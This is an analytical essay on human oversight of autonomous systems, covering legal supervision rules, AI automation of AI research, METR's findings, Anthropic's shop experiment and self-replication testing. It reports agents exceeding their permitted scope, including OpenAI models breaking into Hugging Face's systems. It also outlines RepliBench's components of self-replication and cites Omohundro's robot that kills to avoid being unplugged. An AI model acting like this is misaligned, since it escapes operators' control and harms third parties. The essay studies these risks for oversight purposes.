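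An employer could test whether a supervisor is still paying attention by planting errors in the agent's work. Airport security already uses a similar method, in which software adds images of forbidden objects to X-rays of ordinary bags. If real errors turn up once a month, an employer can learn little about a reviewer from a year of records, but 20 planted errors give a rough idea of how often the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who catches 14 of the 20 has a measured rate of 70%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

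These remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring people's attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike software that makes them stop and think. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, but a reviewer who has just arrived knows less about the project. Neither paper tests whether its proposals work.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's success in learning to judge search results doesn't show that they will adapt to agents without these measures. A search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions while the user is still trying to follow it. This difference matters most when the actions can't be reversed. Someone who lets an agent edit a copy of a document can learn from its mistakes much as they would from a bad search result.

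Designers can also remove the need for a standby human by building a system that reaches a safe state on its own. A car with level 4 driving automation, for example, can pull over without anyone watching it. The nearest equivalent for a software agent is to work on a copy, keep the old version, and stop if a check fails.

Some systems can't easily reach a safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and the robotaxis that stopped during San Francisco's power cut blocked the streets. The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not help when agents act very fast or do something irreversible. Restoring a backup can recover a deleted file, for example, but it can't undo sending an email.

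Human approval is therefore most useful just before an irreversible step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person who receives the wrong evidence, or arrives after the important change, has no meaningful control. If the agent in the earlier example asked for approval of only the five irreversible actions in a session, instead of all 200, the user could spend six minutes on each and take no more time overall. The designers would have to identify those five correctly.

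### People the function needs and people the law requires

The withdrawal test shows whether a system needs someone in order to work, but not whether the law requires that person. Robotaxis might drive well for hours after their remote staff went home, yet the company could be breaking the law within minutes. A taxi service soon fails without its cleaners, but few driverless-car laws mention them.

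A legal requirement to involve a person can still serve a purpose when the machine works well without one. Police officers at a crash need someone to talk to, and someone wrongly identified by a camera needs a human who can correct the mistake. Five sets of rules show how differently lawmakers have approached this requirement.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, and override or disregard its output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person independently confirmed 20% of false matches, only 4% would get past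 both. The benefit would be much smaller if the second person usually trusted the first.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas under a *technical supervisor*. This person, usually remote, can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, such as when a lorry blocks the road beside a solid white line, it stops safely and proposes a way round. The supervisor is in the loop for that manoeuvre but doesn't have to watch the rest of the journey.

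Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys with "no user in charge", in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for how it drives. A licensed operator, normally a company, must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and the government said in 2025 that it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

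California requires driverless car companies to have people who can be reached, but not people who watch the cars. Each car must have a communication link that lets a remote operator follow its location and condition and speak to its passengers. Since July 2026, state law has also required companies to provide a telephone line for emergency services. Officials can send an electronic order to clear an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

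The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote its definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. This includes weapons that an operator on the loop supervises and can override. Much of the human judgment comes before an attack, when senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before use, and when a commander decides where to deploy one.

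A United Nations expert group agreed on a similar definition in 2026, limited to weapons that can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this is still too broad. For example, it could cover a system that shoots down missiles, because debris may land on people.

| Rules | Who must be available | Main powers | Must a person approve each act? |
|---|---|---|---|
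| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversee the system | Interpret, disregard, override, stop | Generally no, but two must normally confirm a biometric match |
| German Road Traffic Act | A technical supervisor | Approve proposed manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle | Only exceptional manoeuvres |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | A licensed operator, for journeys with no user in charge | Detect problems and respond | No |
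| California's driverless-car rules | A remote operator, and staff for emergency calls | Check the car's condition, speak to passengers, redirect the fleet | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators, not necessarily at the moment of attack | Decide on deployment; override some weapons | No, for autonomous weapons |

None of these rules requires a person to approve everything the machine does, which would defeat the purpose of automating it. They differ in whether they give the person a definite task. Germany's supervisor responds to specific requests from the vehicle, so an inspector can check whether each response was prompt and sensible. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of their own bias, which is harder to check and, judging by the experiments on agents, harder to do. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to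 do but rarely address whether people realistically can.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Examples in her 2019 paper include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

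The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

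The Uber safety driver had a working brake and a clear duty to watch the road, so she wasn't powerless, and to that extent she differs from Elish's typical case. But Uber had given her a job that research since the 1950s had shown people do badly, and Uber had more power than she did to change it.

Blaming the system as a whole instead of holding individuals responsible may make people less careful, since nobody in particular has to answer for the result. Victims may also find that each company involved can blame another. A named person with the authority to delay a launch has a reason to ask awkward questions beforehand, and colleagues know whom to warn.

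Naming someone as responsible for a system is fair only if that person has the information, time and power to prevent the harm. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers should have the right expertise, should not benefit from approving the machine's work, and should not have productivity targets that discourage careful checking. The person responsible for a system needn't be the one who watches it. For example, an operator may be best placed to press the stop button, while an executive decides how many machines each operator supervises.

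The UK's Act separates these roles for cars that drive themselves for only part of a journey. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and the company behind the technology answers to the regulator. If the car asks the person to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. The length of that warning matters a great deal, because someone who has legally been ignoring the road has to understand what is happening on it before the responsibility returns.

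## How much of the support work AI agents now do

People answer robotaxis' requests, repair software, update models and check agents' work. If machines could do these tasks, the case that autonomous systems need people would be weaker. In 2019 Richard Cook saw no sign that people's role in keeping software running was shrinking. By 2026, one AI company's agents were writing most of its code and helping to repair its systems.

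### Doing the work, deciding on it and judging it

Supporting an autonomous system involves deciding that something needs repair, repairing it and judging whether the repair worked. An AI agent may be good at one of these and poor at another. Car repair is divided in the same way when a driver hears a grinding noise and takes the car to a garage, a mechanic repairs the brakes, and the driver tests them on the way home.

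Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade at the company that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer decided that the crashes needed investigating and gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic considers it two to three days of normal work. Claude did the repair and also some of the judging, since it tested the fix.

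Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly separates "writing experiment code" from "deciding what experiment to run next" in its proposed catalogue of AI research tasks.

When agents speed up only the doing, the other parts hold up the work. Suppose a team spends 60% of its time writing code and 40% reviewing it. If agents write the code ten times as fast and people review it at the old speed, the job takes 6% + 40% = 46% of the original time, so the team works about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time at all, the team would be only 2.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

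overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the time that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets.

Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck in this way. An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, now reads proposed changes before they enter the company's code. Agents can therefore do some of the judging too, although in a test on past changes this reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

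### What the companies measure

According to Anthropic's records, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This may be an undercount, because the records have gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when including scripts and experimental code.

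These figures measure only who carries out the work. An engineer who types one sentence and gets 500 lines of code is counted as contributing no lines, though the code wouldn't exist without the request. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could decide what to do next. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had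 chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a wider measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and results:

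| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely | About two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a general instruction | Give the instruction and supervise | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and releases a solution | Nothing | None |

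The share at AL4 rose quickly from below 1% in February. But "leads" overstates Claude's role, since a person requests and supervises the work. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky.

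Software also does most of the supervision of these agents. About 30,000 of them were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring program checks each action before it happens, and it blocked over 21,000 of the month's billion or more decisions, about one in 47,000. A second program flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed, or whether those 50 transcripts were the right ones to review.

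OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

A task can therefore count as a success even if a person helped. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and complete 80, but people step in during 45 of those 80. The success rate is 80%, but the agents completed only 35 tasks without help. They might have completed some of the other 45 alone too, but finding out would require the withdrawal test, in which people leave the agents to do those tasks by themselves.

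### What outsiders found

All these figures come from companies that sell the agents. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the research and development section of an Anthropic risk report and found the section's conclusion inadequately supported. It considered the report's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also objected that the report did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

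METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

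AI achieved this mostly as an assistant. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people still control the research, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

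In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR called these polls very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the whole company might be only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work doubles the overall speed if the rest takes as long as before.

METR's report is better evidence than Anthropic's own figures, but outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. But Anthropic's own reporting isn't always biased towards exaggeration. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

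Kirgis and colleagues tested the quality of agents' research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. Still, these cases show why the number of completed experiments or lines of code is a poor measure of research quality.

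Agents do better when people have already decided how to measure success. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

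### Whether the improvement feeds itself

If better models speed up the research that produces still better ones, progress might continue with less and less human effort. That depends on how much each improvement adds to the next.

Suppose the first improvement adds 10% to the original speed of research, and each later one adds 0.8 times as much as the one before. The gains are then 10%, 8%, 6.4% and so on, and their total approaches 10% / (1 − 0.8) = 50%. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the previous one, the tenth adds about 52% and the total grows without limit. The two cases look much alike early on, so we can't tell from a doubling of speed which one Anthropic is in.

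In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds its own successor, less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the obstacles several times.

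If AI could sustain its own research without human researchers, it would still need people in other roles. Anthropic expects that if AI could fully improve itself, the supply of computing power would largely determine how fast it improved. People make the chips, build the power lines and replace failed servers, so the research could still stop without technicians.

### Why a long task is not long endurance

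METR also produces the best-known measure of what agents can do alone, the *time horizon*. It doesn't measure the same thing as the withdrawal test, although news reports often make it sound that way by saying "this model can work for 12 hours".

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rates the difficulty of each task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon at that rate might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes an expert 12 hours, and it would fail at half of such tasks.

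The success rate makes an enormous difference. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two published figures give *b* ≈ 0.58. On the same curve, success reaches 99% only when tasks are as short as about seven seconds. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do dependably.

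Upkeep requires that dependability because it consists of many tasks in a row. Eight hours is enough time for about 18 tasks of 27 minutes each. If a model has an independent 80% chance of completing each task, it has about a 2% chance of completing all 18. That chance would be higher if the agent corrected its own mistakes and lower if early mistakes spoiled later tasks.

Later models have much longer horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. But people still supply the task, the computer and the scoring method. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

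### An agent that ran a shop

Running a business is a closer test of self-sufficiency, because the work never ends and the money can run out. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves when Claude asked.

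The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It let employees talk it into discounts and told some customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also didn't accept a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which it had given the shop newer models, software for tracking stock and customers, and a second agent acting as chief executive. Strict procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, helped a good deal. The business also opened in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But the agent was still open to bad ideas. It was ready to agree to a contract fixing a future price for onions until somebody pointed out that American law forbids trading onion futures. Wall Street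 Journal reporters who tested a similar shop persuaded its agent to give away its stock, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

The second phase shows that better models and tools can turn an unprofitable shop into one that usually makes money, but the shop still depended on people. If the people who filled the shelves had stopped, it would have run out of stock within days, however well the agent set its prices. Staff at Anthropic and Andon Labs, not the agent, also made the most important repair when they rebuilt the business between the phases.

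### Acting without permission and surviving without support

The shopkeeper mostly did what people asked, sometimes too readily. Other agents in 2026 did things that nobody had authorised. In one case, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering the break-in. In other incidents, people also stopped the runs when they found that agents had exceeded their permitted scope.

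These agents were self-directed enough to choose harmful steps that their operators hadn't requested, but not self-sufficient enough to keep running once people withdrew the computers. A self-directed agent can do damage without being very self-sufficient. OpenAI could stop its models, but only after they had got into another company's systems.

An agent that could copy itself to other computers would be harder to stop. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divided that ability into components, including obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files, and keeping the copy running. The institute tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model averaged above 50% in 15 of the groups when one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that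 would keep running for long.

Allowing ten attempts makes sense for a warning, because one success could be serious, but it also raises scores. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An agent working alone would also have to complete the components in order. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

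The institute reported in December 2025 that the success rate of the best models on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. It cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. These scores probably understate what current models can do, since they have improved since then.

Even a copy that escaped its developer would depend on technicians and power companies to keep its computers running, though they would only have to go on doing their jobs.

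### Who sets the goals

People set the overall goal in all of these cases, even when agents chose the steps. Johnson and Verdicchio's *AI Anxiety* argues that people will always have a role like this. It compares predictions of AI running without people to a stock exchange where programs keep trading although nobody wants money and no companies stand behind the shares. Johnson and Verdicchio's other paper extends the argument to machines that design machines. One machine may give another its goal, but the chain leads back to a human designer.

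They are replying to two writers who think AI could take over the choice of goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a machine that improves its own ability to improve, conceals its plans while it is weak, and then pursues goals its designers never gave it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that even a harmless goal can lead to dangerous ones. His example is a chess-playing robot that kills to avoid being unplugged, because it can't win games without power.

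OpenAI's staff gave its agents their tasks and tools, but didn't ask them to break into Hugging Face. Tracing a goal back to a person doesn't show that the person chose, or would accept, every step towards it. The incident supports Omohundro's claim that harmful intermediate goals can arise from ordinary ones. It's much weaker evidence for Bostrom's machine, since people set the original task and could end the run.

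The stock exchange comparison works best for activities that depend on what people value. It works less well for a power station, which would produce electricity whether or not anyone wanted it. Whether machines could keep it running is a practical question, and the answer could change as robots improve. At present the evidence favours Johnson and Verdicchio. Anthropic's index rates none of the company's research as fully autonomous, and a person had to stock the shelves in its shop.

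Claude's results at choosing the next research step improved within months, and Anthropic suggests that "research taste" may be another skill that models fail at for a time and then learn. But a judge can score a next step only because the investigation already has an aim, and no comparable test can show what an AI company, or anyone else, should aim for. People could still hand over the choice of aims unintentionally, by approving an agent's proposals until they stopped considering any others.

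Johnson and Verdicchio accept that careless human decisions could let AI get out of control. They write that people might still be able to switch the machines off, but the consequences would be worse the more people depended on them. After its 2025 outage, Amazon could disable its faulty automation because engineers understood enough to manage without it for a while. Managing without automation may be harder where agents write most of the code. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".
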